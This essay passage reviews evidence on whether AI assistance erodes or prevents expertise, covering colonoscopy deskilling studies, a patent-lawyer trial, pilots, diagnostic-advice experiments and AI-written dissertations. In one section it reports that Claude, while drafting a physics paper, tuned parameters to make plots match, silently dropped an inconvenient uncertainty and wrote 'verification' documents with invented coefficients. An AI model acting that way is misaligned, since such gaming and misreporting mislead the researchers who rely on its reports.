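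Baker, like Karamanis, learned his trade before he had AI tools. His experience is good evidence that a trained mathematician can learn more with AI, but it doesn't show how someone becomes one, and departments don't know either. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) asks what graduate programmes should assess now that students can produce fluent mathematics without understanding it. *Hostages* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, has a section called "Exercises" that includes the question of how to supervise a thesis.

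### What school mathematics can show about proof

The experiments on fractions and school algebra are weak evidence about learning to prove theorems. The Turkish students practised a method and then used it on a nearly identical question. Liu's participants did the same with skills they had learned as children. A mathematician has to find the method, often over months, and may first have to work out which question to ask. None of the experiments measured that kind of work, and the longest delay before a planned test was a few minutes. The ALEKS data cover years, but only at the level of an introductory college course.

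Two findings probably carry over: people often take an easy answer even when the exercise is meant as practice, and they don't notice what they have lost. Both have more to do with how people behave when an easy answer is available than with fractions. The loss could be larger in research mathematics, where finding the method is most of the work. It could also be smaller if, as with code, having to explain and reuse the work makes students learn what they skipped.

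Gowers believes that struggling with problems will remain worthwhile. He argues that people who have solved hard problems understand problem-solving in a way that people who have only read solutions do not, and that this will make them better at working with AI, just as good programmers get more out of coding tools. This is the strong version of premise 1, and it deserves some weight because Gowers has trained many mathematicians. But he has never been able to compare his students with equally able ones who read solutions instead.

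Comparing what students learn with and without a model is now easier. The questions that models have recently solved are new to students, have known answers, and are about as hard as a first research problem. A department could give one to each of its new students, let a random half use a model, and a month later ask everyone to prove a related result alone.

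## Do trained professionals lose skill when AI assists them?

Most people in the experiments so far were learning something new. Studies of deskilling follow people who already have the skill, usually for months or years rather than an hour. Their results conflict. After their clinics introduced AI, experienced Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before, but a longer study of the same task was more reassuring. In a randomised trial, experienced patent lawyers did better unaided work after three months with an AI tool. Junior lawyers, who have more in common with doctoral students, did not improve on average.

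### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems analyse the live video and mark suspected growths on the screen. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI assistance raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

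In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at how well doctors do when the AI is off. Four Polish centres installed an AI system in late 2021 for a trial in which it was randomly switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

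The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had thought there might be a small effect and had assumed experienced clinicians would be less affected.

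The number of *advanced* adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not detectably change. This is only slightly reassuring, because they were rare enough that the study could have missed a sizeable drop.

### What else could have lowered the rate

The random choice of days makes patients examined with and without AI comparable only within the months after installation. To compare those months reliably with the months before, the researchers would have needed similar centres that never installed AI, and they had none.

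Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before installation to 1,382 after it, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the extra patients may have had fewer growths to find. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the intestine while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to show whether they were hurrying. Adjusting for patients' sex and whether they were over 60 hardly changed the result, but it can't rule out other differences between the patients.

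In the months after installation, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% when they worked without it before installation. If AI adds about eight percentage points, their rate should have gone up. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors in those trials worse at unaided examinations. That is possible, but busier clinics or healthier patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, which is roughly what happened.

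The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a difference that could be due to chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Rates also fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest before AI. Budzyń and colleagues note that some of this could be regression to the mean.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that over-reliance on AI might be part of the reason. The paper suggests that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. It cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors were worse at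 detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. The detection rate would fall the same way whether doctors had lost the skill or had only got into the habit of waiting for the marker, but the habit might fade after a few weeks without AI, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

### A longer study of the same task

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results "a reassuring signal".

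This is some evidence against the Polish result. Three years gives skills much more time to decay and makes a single busy winter matter less. But this study is also observational. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons besides AI, and that improvement could hide a modest loss of skill, just as a general decline could be mistaken for one. The two studies point in opposite directions and have related weaknesses, so the safest conclusion is that nobody yet knows whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy.

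### Three months with 133 patent lawyers

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, 2026) gave patent lawyers an AI writing tool for three months and then tested them without it. David Autor is an economist at MIT, and his six co-authors work at Google. A patent application describes an invention and includes *claims*, sentences that define exactly what the patent protects. An inventor can lose much of that protection because of a badly chosen word, and lawyers need years of supervised practice to write good claims.

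In *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean account of the trial, Park (2026) reports that eleven law firms that regularly handle Google's patents took part. Within each firm, the researchers randomly gave two-thirds of the lawyers access to the tool, InFlow, which made 90 lawyers with AI and 43 without. InFlow could rewrite a selected passage, insert new text, point out inconsistencies, and comment on a draft as an editor, an expert or a reader might. The lawyers could therefore choose whether to use it as a substitute for their own work or as a complement to it.

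After about ten days, everyone drafted part of a patent for a fictional invention. After about 90 days, they did the same for a harder invention. Only the AI group could use AI for these drafts. After the second draft, everyone did a different task without AI, called *redlining*, which meant correcting a patent draft full of errors. Some of the errors were what patent lawyers call "patent profanity", such as describing a feature as "essential", which narrows what the patent covers. Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

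| Task | AI allowed for | Lawyers who finished (without AI access / with it) | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | AI group only | 35 / 70 | 0.34 SD, larger among juniors |
| Drafting, day 90 | AI group only | 31 / 67 | 0.38 SD, larger among juniors |
| Redlining, day 90 | Nobody | 29 / 62 | 0.32 SD overall; 0.45 SD among seniors, none on average among juniors |

The overall redlining figure comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on AI and work. It is the most important number for deskilling because it means lawyers who had used AI for three months did better without it than lawyers who had never had it. They gained at least as much in reviewing as they may have lost by handing over some of their drafting.

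The results differed by experience, which the overall average does not show. The researchers counted lawyers with at least seven years' experience as senior. Among juniors, the AI group did no better on average than the others, but its scores were more spread out. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Rodchenko, describes these scores as "splitting into more strong scores and more low scores".

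Juniors had gained the most while using the tool, so a partner at their firm who saw only their drafts would have thought they were catching up. Autor told Fortune that "young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). The title refers to the possibility that AI narrows the gap between what juniors and seniors produce while widening the gap in what they can do alone.

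### Why seniors might gain more

Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI assistance into lasting skill. A senior lawyer who reads a suggested claim can see that it is too narrow, work out why, and fix it, and over three months gets a lot of practice in reviewing. A junior who can't see the fault will accept the claim and learn nothing from it, or may learn to write claims that way. This would also explain why better-prepared students got more out of ChatGPT in the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues. It is one argument for the common advice to train first and use AI later.

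The split among juniors would then depend on how each of them used the tool. Some may have asked it to criticise their drafts and tried to understand its objections, while others may have let it write for them, and these two groups would end up at opposite ends of the distribution. This is plausible, but the trial randomised access to the tool, not how people used it.

Chance is the simplest of several other explanations. According to Park, only 24 juniors took the redlining test, seven of them in the group without AI. Seven people give only a very rough idea of how much junior lawyers' scores normally vary, so the wider spread among the other 17 may mean little. The averages are no more reliable. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that chance could move the difference between them by about 0.9 SD either way, so the juniors might have gained as much as the seniors, or lost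 as much. The trial gives clearer evidence that AI helped the 67 seniors than that it helped the juniors, but it is not strong evidence that AI helped the seniors more.

The small numbers are partly the result of recruitment. The trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), describes a plan for up to 350 participants, with lawyers reviewing flawed drafts in both rounds of testing. They did so only in the second round, so nobody can tell whether the low-scoring juniors got worse during the three months or were weak reviewers to begin with.

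The choice of test may also have favoured seniors, because redlining resembles the reviewing that senior lawyers do, whereas juniors spend more of their time drafting. Drafting was the skill the lawyers had partly handed over to AI and the one most likely to have suffered. Nobody tested it without AI at the end, so it is unknown whether the juniors became worse or better at it.

Finally, an AI model wrote the flawed draft. Lawyers who had spent three months with an AI writing tool may have learned what such tools typically get wrong, which would raise their redlining scores without improving their judgement of patents written by people. That skill would be useful, particularly now that models write so many drafts, but narrower than the "stronger judgment" that Autor and Rodchenko describe.

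In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) adds that Google paid for the trial and that three months is too short to establish effects on a career. Nearly a third of the lawyers also dropped out before the redlining test, but the rate was about the same in both groups, which makes dropout less likely to explain the overall result.

The tools have also changed since the trial, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house lawyers at Google and Meta say that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI to those drafted by people. A junior lawyer with a tool this good could have it write the whole draft, and would have less reason to find fault with the result.

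### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors or lawyers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested what pilots could still do without automation. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, and varied how much automation the pilots could use.

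Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. If so, pilots who keep working out where the aircraft should be and checking this against the display get some of the practice they would get from flying without it. An experienced researcher could do the same with an agent by predicting each result before looking at it.

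The researchers tested only sixteen pilots and had no earlier tests to compare them with, so some pilots may never have been very good at the tasks they struggled with. Pilots whose minds wander in the cockpit may also differ from other pilots in ways unrelated to automation. Still, the pattern is not encouraging for research, which mostly requires the kind of skill the pilots found harder. By analogy, a physicist who has used agents for ten years could probably still write a program, but might be slower to notice that its output makes no sense.

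### Doctors who train with AI from the start

The pilots and the doctors in the Polish study all had their skills already when the researchers tested them. Greengrass and other medical writers worry that doctors who are just beginning their training may never develop those skills, a problem known as never-skilling.

The worry starts from how doctors learn to diagnose. A trainee examines a patient or a scan, commits to an opinion, and finds out from a supervisor or a later test whether it was right. If a model provides a diagnosis first, the trainee only has to agree with it, so they skip the search and don't find out what they would have missed. The hospital may not notice, since patients get the right diagnosis as long as the model is right. But the trainee will eventually be a senior doctor who has to catch the model's mistakes. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science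 and Technology, extends this argument to scientists who lead research groups. It grants that chief clinicians and principal investigators will still need deep expertise, but warns that AI may undermine the training that has produced it.

The argument is reasonable, but direct evidence from medical training is missing. The least experienced doctor in the Polish study had been practising for eight years, and Budzyń and colleagues call for studies of less experienced ones. Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices. A randomised trial has tested the Polish centres' AI system with doctors still learning colonoscopy, but it compared their detection rates with and without the AI and did not test whether those who trained with it could later find growths alone.

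For now, the medical case for never-skilling relies on evidence from other fields, such as Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers and the study of junior patent lawyers. The lawyers' results support it only weakly. As far as such a small sample can show, junior lawyers with AI learned no more about reviewing than those without it, but they didn't clearly learn less. Minnesota's law students, who had even less experience, wrote better memos without AI after using it on an earlier one.

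### How much these jobs resemble research

Colonoscopy is the least like research. The doctor spends a few minutes looking for a known kind of object, and the AI helps with that search. An astronomer who inspects images for artefacts does something similar, but it is a small part of the job. Doctors and researchers do share one problem: they seldom hear about what they missed. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma only if the doctor found it, just as a referee's report is useful only for the errors the referee noticed.

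Flying requires more reasoning, but a pilot usually has a correct procedure to follow. Airline pilots must also show regularly in a simulator that they can cope when systems fail. Researchers face no such test after their doctorate. A scientist who delegated as much as an airline pilot does could lose more skill than the pilots did, and the loss might take longer to notice.

Of the three, patent law is the closest to research. The work takes hours or days, the right answer is partly a matter of judgement, and the expert graders agreed only moderately (their scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.59). Redlining also resembles reviewing a paper, because the reader has to find faults in a document that may look finished. But inventors bring lawyers their inventions, whereas researchers have to decide what is worth investigating, which the trial did not test.

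The junior lawyers were also further along than a new doctoral student, since they had qualified and some had been practising for years. If people do need a foundation to learn from AI, first-year students would probably learn less from it than these juniors did. Bob's situation was also worse because his agent wrote the paper, whereas the lawyers used their tool on drafts they were writing themselves.

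## Can a researcher judge a model's work without having learned to do it?

Premise 3 is that checking a model's work takes judgement that researchers gain by doing such work themselves. The evidence only partly supports this. People with more training usually catch more of a model's errors, but experts also miss many. A good test can let someone check a result they could not have produced, though it still seems to take an expert to design such a test or know that a problem has one.

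### A physics paper in two weeks

The fullest account of an expert checking a model's research is *Vibe Physics*, an essay by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz that Anthropic published in March 2026. Schwartz describes how he had Claude Opus 4.5 write a theoretical physics paper during the last two weeks of December 2025.

When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists summarise its shape in a single number, the C-parameter. Theory predicts how often each value should occur, but the usual approximations give meaningless results near a kink in the distribution called the "Sudakov shoulder". Schwartz wanted Claude to fix the prediction there. He picked the problem because it resembled the safe, well-defined projects he gives to second-year doctoral students, and because he was confident he could solve it himself.

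He allowed himself to give Claude only written instructions. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on calculations by other companies' models. No leading model could write the paper from a single request, so he had Claude work through a plan of 102 small tasks. After three days it had finished 65 of them and produced a 20-page draft. Before he read the draft closely, the equations seemed right and the plots looked as he expected.

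The table lists the main errors he found and what a reader would probably have needed to notice each one.

| What Claude did | What it took to notice |
|---|---|
| Adjusted parameters to make plots match, instead of finding the errors | Seeing that one term in a formula looked odd, and pressing Claude about it |
| Left one of three sources of uncertainty out of a plot because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve | Knowing the standard procedure, and checking that Claude had followed it |
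| Wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper | Comparing the documents with the paper |
| Asserted, without deriving it, how low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter, and got it wrong | Sensing that the setup was off, and asking for a fresh derivation |
| Copied the paper's central formula from a different physical system | Knowing how the formula has to change from one system to another |
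| Made a mistake in a standard subtraction, as GPT and Gemini also did | Knowing the technique better than all three models |

A careful student could have caught the invented coefficients by comparing two documents. The error in the central formula was much harder to catch. The formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, and everything later in the paper depended on it. Schwartz writes that the formula looked natural and that even he did not spot the problem right away. He then needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part was wrong and asked for a new derivation from first principles, Claude fixed the formula and redid the calculations.

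Claude could therefore do the physics, but it needed somebody to see that the first version was suspect and to name the standard checks. Claude ran each check in about five minutes, whereas Schwartz thinks a student who didn't know how to do them might take two weeks. A student supervising Claude could probably have found a list of standard checks in a textbook, but the ability to sense that a natural-looking formula is wrong is harder to get from a book.

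Nobody gave the same draft to a less experienced physicist, so the essay can't show how many errors such a person would have missed. It also can't include any errors that Schwartz missed himself. He says he was glad to hand over the fitting and statistical analysis, but acknowledges that such grunt work is one of the main ways graduate students learn. He had done his own share years earlier.

### Thirty integrals and a strict test

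Models improved a great deal over the next ten months, and Schwartz also changed how he checked them. In *BootLoops* (2026), he describes a collection of programs for exact calculations that a model can run and extend. Claude wrote most of the programs. With them, he and Claude found formulas for thirty Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict the outcomes of particle collisions. Fifteen of the formulas appear to be new.

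Such formulas are hard to find but easy to check, because a separate method can compute an integral's value to as many digits as needed. Schwartz accepts a formula only if it matches this value to at least 30 digits, at points not used to find the formula. In December Claude had adjusted parameters until a plot looked right, but a formula adjusted that way would almost certainly fail this test. For the fifteen integrals that other physicists had already solved, Schwartz used the published formulas only for a final comparison, and all fifteen agreed.

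Some of the checks in BootLoops catch mistakes that ordinary caution would miss. Schwartz gives the example of a simple rule that generates each number in a sequence from the two before it. After a hundred steps the correct answer is about 6, but ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, gives 100. A cautious researcher who repeated the calculation with 50 digits would get 100 again and might feel reassured. BootLoops carries a guaranteed error bound along with every number and reports only the digits that the bound supports.

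This counts against a strict reading of premise 3. According to Schwartz, a model makes these tools easy to use "even for someone who does not fully understand how they work", so a student could presumably get a reliable integral without being able to derive one. But Schwartz set the goals and the standards, and he knew that integrals of this kind can be checked independently. A student also can't learn from the test whether their physics problem requires this integral.

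The paper does not report how often Claude made mistakes during the project, so it is hard to say how much of the progress since December came from better models and how much from better checks. Anthropic funded the project.

Where no such test exists, researchers can ask a second model to check the first. *Elliptic master integrals and the one-loop cosmological wavefunction* (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 for many of its computations and an OpenAI model to check them, and its authors take full responsibility for the results. A second model is useful, but it may make the same mistake as the first. In December Schwartz found a few calculations in which Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed some terms.

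### Who notices wrong advice

Nobody seems to have given trained and untrained researchers the same flawed AI analysis and counted the errors each group found. The closest controlled evidence comes from medicine, where experimenters can have an AI system give wrong advice on purpose.

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, asked 47 medical students and first-year doctors to judge from lung scans and measurements whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. Each participant assessed one patient alone, one with correct AI advice and one with incorrect advice. They were right 77% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice. Of the 44 participants whose incorrect-advice case counted, 36 had initially formed the right view, so at least 12 must have abandoned it. One participant noticed several signs of COPD, read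 the AI's conflicting advice, and settled on a milder, incorrect diagnosis that fitted it.

The same team tested 12 radiologists who averaged about nine years of experience. They considered the scans in more detail than the novices did, but were not detectably more accurate when the advice was wrong, and they ignored correct advice more often. Twelve people are too few to show that experience makes no difference.

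*Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* describes a larger experiment on chest X-rays, in which specialist training did seem to help. After inaccurate advice, 27% of the 138 radiologists gave an incorrect diagnosis, compared with 41% of the 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Some of these doctors might have been wrong without any advice. Even so, 27% is a high failure rate for specialists doing their own job. Jussupow and colleagues cite an older study of mammograms in which experienced doctors failed to overrule 33% to 48% of a system's incorrect advice.

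The most recent evidence is an experiment that Orson Xu of Columbia University and his colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions from images with the help of an AI prediction, and some also got an explanation from a language model. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, says these explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI was wrong.

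However, the two groups did different tasks. As Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had to identify possible diseases. The results for medical students are therefore more informative. The students had the relevant knowledge but little practice, and they deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The people who deferred most also did worst without AI.

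Xu thinks that doctors test the AI's explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas novices use the explanation to form an opinion. In his words, "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". If he is right, that is a good reason to believe premise 3. A student who can't do an analysis has no independent answer to compare with the model's, even if the model explains its answer fluently.

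Xu's account also fits his team's finding that even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Jussupow and colleagues found less support for this. They had 21 other novices look at the scan before seeing the advice, and these novices were not detectably more accurate when the advice was wrong, though the group was small.

People also accept wrong answers to questions that they could have worked out. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Shaw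 and Nave call adopting a model's answers uncritically "cognitive surrender".

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time, but many would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall of 14 percentage points in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm. People who did well on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, but the test measured general ability rather than training in a field. Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment is more relevant to training, since people who had used an assistant fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill closest to checking a model's code.

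### Whether better models would solve the problem

In March 2026 Schwartz spoke to early-career physicists at a conference in Denver. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) shows one of his slides, which read "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." If that is right, it may matter less and less whether people can catch a model's errors.

In this example with invented numbers, a model produces 100 results. The reviewer is either an expert who catches 80% of errors or a novice who catches 30%.

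| Reviewer | Errors left if 5% of results are wrong | Errors left if 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0.5 |
| Novice (catches 30%) | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Expert (catches 80%) | 1 | 0.1 |

The expert always leaves fewer errors than the novice, but switching to the better model reduces errors more than having the expert review instead of the novice. The better model's unchecked results contain fewer errors on average than the worse model's results after the expert has reviewed them. This is a strong reply to premise 3 for somebody who only wants reliable results.

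It depends on how many results the model produces, though. If the better model also produces ten times as many, the expert again misses one error and the novice misses 3.5. Something like this may already be happening. Schwartz estimates that Claude made his research about ten times faster, and he typically runs four or five projects at once, moving between windows to check the output.

The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. As models improve, they will presumably stop making obvious mistakes, such as quoting coefficients that are not in the paper, before they stop making subtler ones, such as getting the central formula wrong. Both reviewers would then catch a smaller share of the errors. The expert's advantage could shrink if the remaining errors are too subtle for anyone to catch, or grow if only an expert could catch them.

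Someone also has to check that the error rate is as low as 0.5%. Reviewers who catch every error can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5% if they check 600 results and find no errors. If they catch only 30% of errors, the same finding would be consistent with a rate of up to about 1.7%. A field with poorly trained reviewers would therefore tend to overestimate how reliable its models are.

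A weak reviewer can even make good results worse. Jussupow and colleagues estimate that, with advice that is right 90% of the time, their novices would be right 87% of the time. That is much better than the 77% they managed alone, but worse than the 90% they would get by always accepting the advice. By the same arithmetic, the novices' own judgement stops helping once the advice is right more than about 85% of the time. These estimates assume that the novices would treat a better system's advice the same way, which they might not.

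So deferring to a model is sometimes sensible. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly says that whether clinicians should defer depends on the quality of the recommendation and their grounds for accepting it. But if everyone in a field defers, nobody will find the errors that remain.

### Paying attention when errors are rare

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Jussupow and colleagues cite research on automated systems in which people become less vigilant because the system usually performs well, and then miss its occasional errors. In the illustration, suppose the expert's catch rate falls from 80% to 30% when only one result in 200 is wrong. The expert would then miss 0.35 errors per 100 results instead of 0.1. That is still fewer than the one error they missed with the worse model, but it is no better than the novice, so the lost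 vigilance would cancel the benefit of the expert's training.

The experiments on wrong advice can't show how large this effect is, because Jussupow's team and Shaw and Nave both had the AI give wrong answers about half the time, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a research tool. They do suggest that frequent errors are not enough to keep people alert. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident with the chatbot than without it (77% against 65%), and those it gave more wrong answers were not detectably less confident, though nobody had told them which answers were wrong. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave offered incentives for each puzzle and gave people feedback on their answers, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

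Research groups could measure their vigilance by borrowing a method from BootLoops. A program's search that seems complete may have skipped cases because of a bug, so Schwartz recommends planting a known answer of the right kind and size and checking that the program finds it. A group could similarly add known errors to a model's output before members review it. The group would learn how many of these errors each person catches, and the reviewers would get regular feedback and a reason to keep looking.

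### What a computer-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a program can check reasoning more reliably than any reviewer. In Lean, a short program called the *kernel* checks each proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The announcement of the Riemann proof that Willison quotes begins "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". By the next day, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checkers, so the result no longer depended on anyone's belief, and nobody had to read all 17 million lines.

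A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The hypothesis is that this function is zero only at certain negative whole numbers and at points whose real part is ½. If somebody mistakenly wrote a formal statement that covered only points with a real part greater than 1, a short proof would pass every check but establish nothing new, because mathematicians have long known that the function has no zeros there.

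Smaller differences can matter too. Lean's main mathematics library sets 1/0 equal to 0 because its functions need a value everywhere, so a formula in Lean can mean something slightly different from the same formula in a textbook. A person has to check the statement and the definitions it uses for such differences. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state and is well known to thousands of mathematicians. It would be harder for a theorem about objects that a model has just defined, because perhaps only a specialist could tell whether the definitions capture anything of interest.

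People also have to work out why a theorem matters and which ideas in its proof could be useful elsewhere. A student who knew only that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed the checker would know that the hypothesis is true, but not why.

With formal checking, a researcher no longer has to judge whether each step of a proof is valid, but still has to judge whether the statement is the right one to prove. Formal checking helps much less in fields that depend on data. Lean could prove that difference-in-differences gives the right estimate if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. It could not show that two actual groups would have done so, which is the kind of question social scientists mostly have to judge.

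### Supervising research on AI

AI companies increasingly have models lead parts of their research while people supervise. Much of this work has no equivalent of a proof checker or a 30-digit test. If a new training method raises a model's score on a benchmark, the method may be better, or some of the benchmark's questions may have been in the training data. A supervisor who has run such experiments and been fooled by them will probably ask which it was, but one who has only read finished reports may not.

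Missing an error could also do more harm in AI safety research than in particle physics. When Claude left out an uncertainty because it looked too large, the worst likely outcome was a misleading plot in a specialised paper. The same shortcut in a study of whether a new model is safe could lead a company to release a dangerous one. If the company then used that model to run and check its next experiments, the original mistake might become harder to find.

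Most people who supervise this research today presumably learned to run experiments before a model could do it for them. If Premise 3 is true, we should therefore expect little trouble now and more once people who trained with agents take over, so a good record so far would not be much evidence against it.

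## How much do doctoral students already delegate?

The best count of AI use in doctoral training comes from dissertations. A detection program classified 29% of the abstracts in science and engineering dissertations filed in the United States in early 2026 as AI-written, and presumably few of these students disclosed it. Students also use AI for tasks such as reading, coding and data analysis. This evidence doesn't show how much they learned, because nobody has tested the same students without AI.

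### 226,000 dissertations

For *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) collected the dissertations of nearly everyone who earned a science or engineering doctorate at a US university between January 2019 and May 2026, about 226,000 people. Their totals closely match an annual government census of new doctorates, except in engineering, where they reach about 85% of the census figure. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a piece of text.

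Pangram, an AI-text detector, detected no AI writing before 2023. *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the share of AI-written abstracts as 1.7% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, so most of these students had used AI for more than fixing a sentence or two.

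The same team later examined philosophy dissertations for Weinberg, who reported the results in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026). They found AI writing in 1.3% of dissertations from 2024, 7.8% from 2025 and 11.1% so far from 2026, though they had analysed only about a quarter of the dissertations they expected for 2026. Philosophers seem to be adopting AI writing a year or two after scientists.

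### How far to trust the detector

Pangram could wrongly flag human writing or miss AI writing. Older dissertations are a good check on the first error, because students could hardly have used AI to write them. If Pangram wrongly flagged even 1% of human abstracts, it would have flagged about 300 a year before ChatGPT came out, but it flagged essentially none. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) got a similar result in *How do we know if writing is AI?* when he ran Pangram on economics papers from 2022.

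This check is incomplete because people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, so a student's own prose in 2026 could look more like a model's than prose from 2021 did. Testing old dissertations also can't measure how much AI writing Pangram misses. Pangram may not detect an abstract that a model drafted if the student then reworked every sentence, so the true share could be above 29%.

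Some students might also use AI to write only the abstract, so Gross and colleagues ran Pangram on the full text of a random sample of dissertations across fields and years. They confirmed that AI writing in the abstract is a reasonable stand-in for AI writing in the full text.

The flag is a much poorer measure of delegated thinking. A student who works out an argument in Mandarin and has a model put it into English is flagged just like Bob, whose agent did both the work and the writing. A student whose agent ran the whole analysis, but who wrote it up by hand, is not flagged. The 29% therefore includes some students who did their own thinking and leaves out some who delegated it.

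### Who uses it, and who admits it

AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries and in lower-ranked programmes. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports the same language difference among scientists generally. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* notes that non-native speakers often find the tools helpful in a research culture that values fluent presentation. Some of these students probably lost practice in writing English but little practice in reasoning. The difference between programmes is harder to explain. Supervisors in lower-ranked programmes may have less time to edit drafts, but the data can't show this.

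Gross and colleagues disclose on the first page of their paper that Claude Fable 5.1 drafted parts of it and that they revised the drafts substantially. Fewer than 5% of 2026 dissertations contain such a disclosure. Even if every disclosure came from a student with an AI-written abstract, more than four-fifths of such students disclosed nothing. Some may not have known they should, since few universities have AI rules that explicitly mention dissertations.

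### Why fewer of them became academics

Gross and colleagues also matched graduates to their LinkedIn profiles and compared people who had finished the same programme in the same year. Those with AI-written dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. The pattern was strongest among graduates who had also taken their first degree in the United States. 李 reports that AI users in that group were 17% less likely than the others to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry.

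The researchers call careers "a potential proxy" for the quality of a scientist's training, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether AI harmed anyone's ability. Delegation may have produced weaker scientists, whom universities then declined to hire. A simpler explanation fits the result equally well. Gross says that students who plan to leave academia may be more willing to let AI write their dissertations, because they don't expect anyone to judge them by those dissertations.

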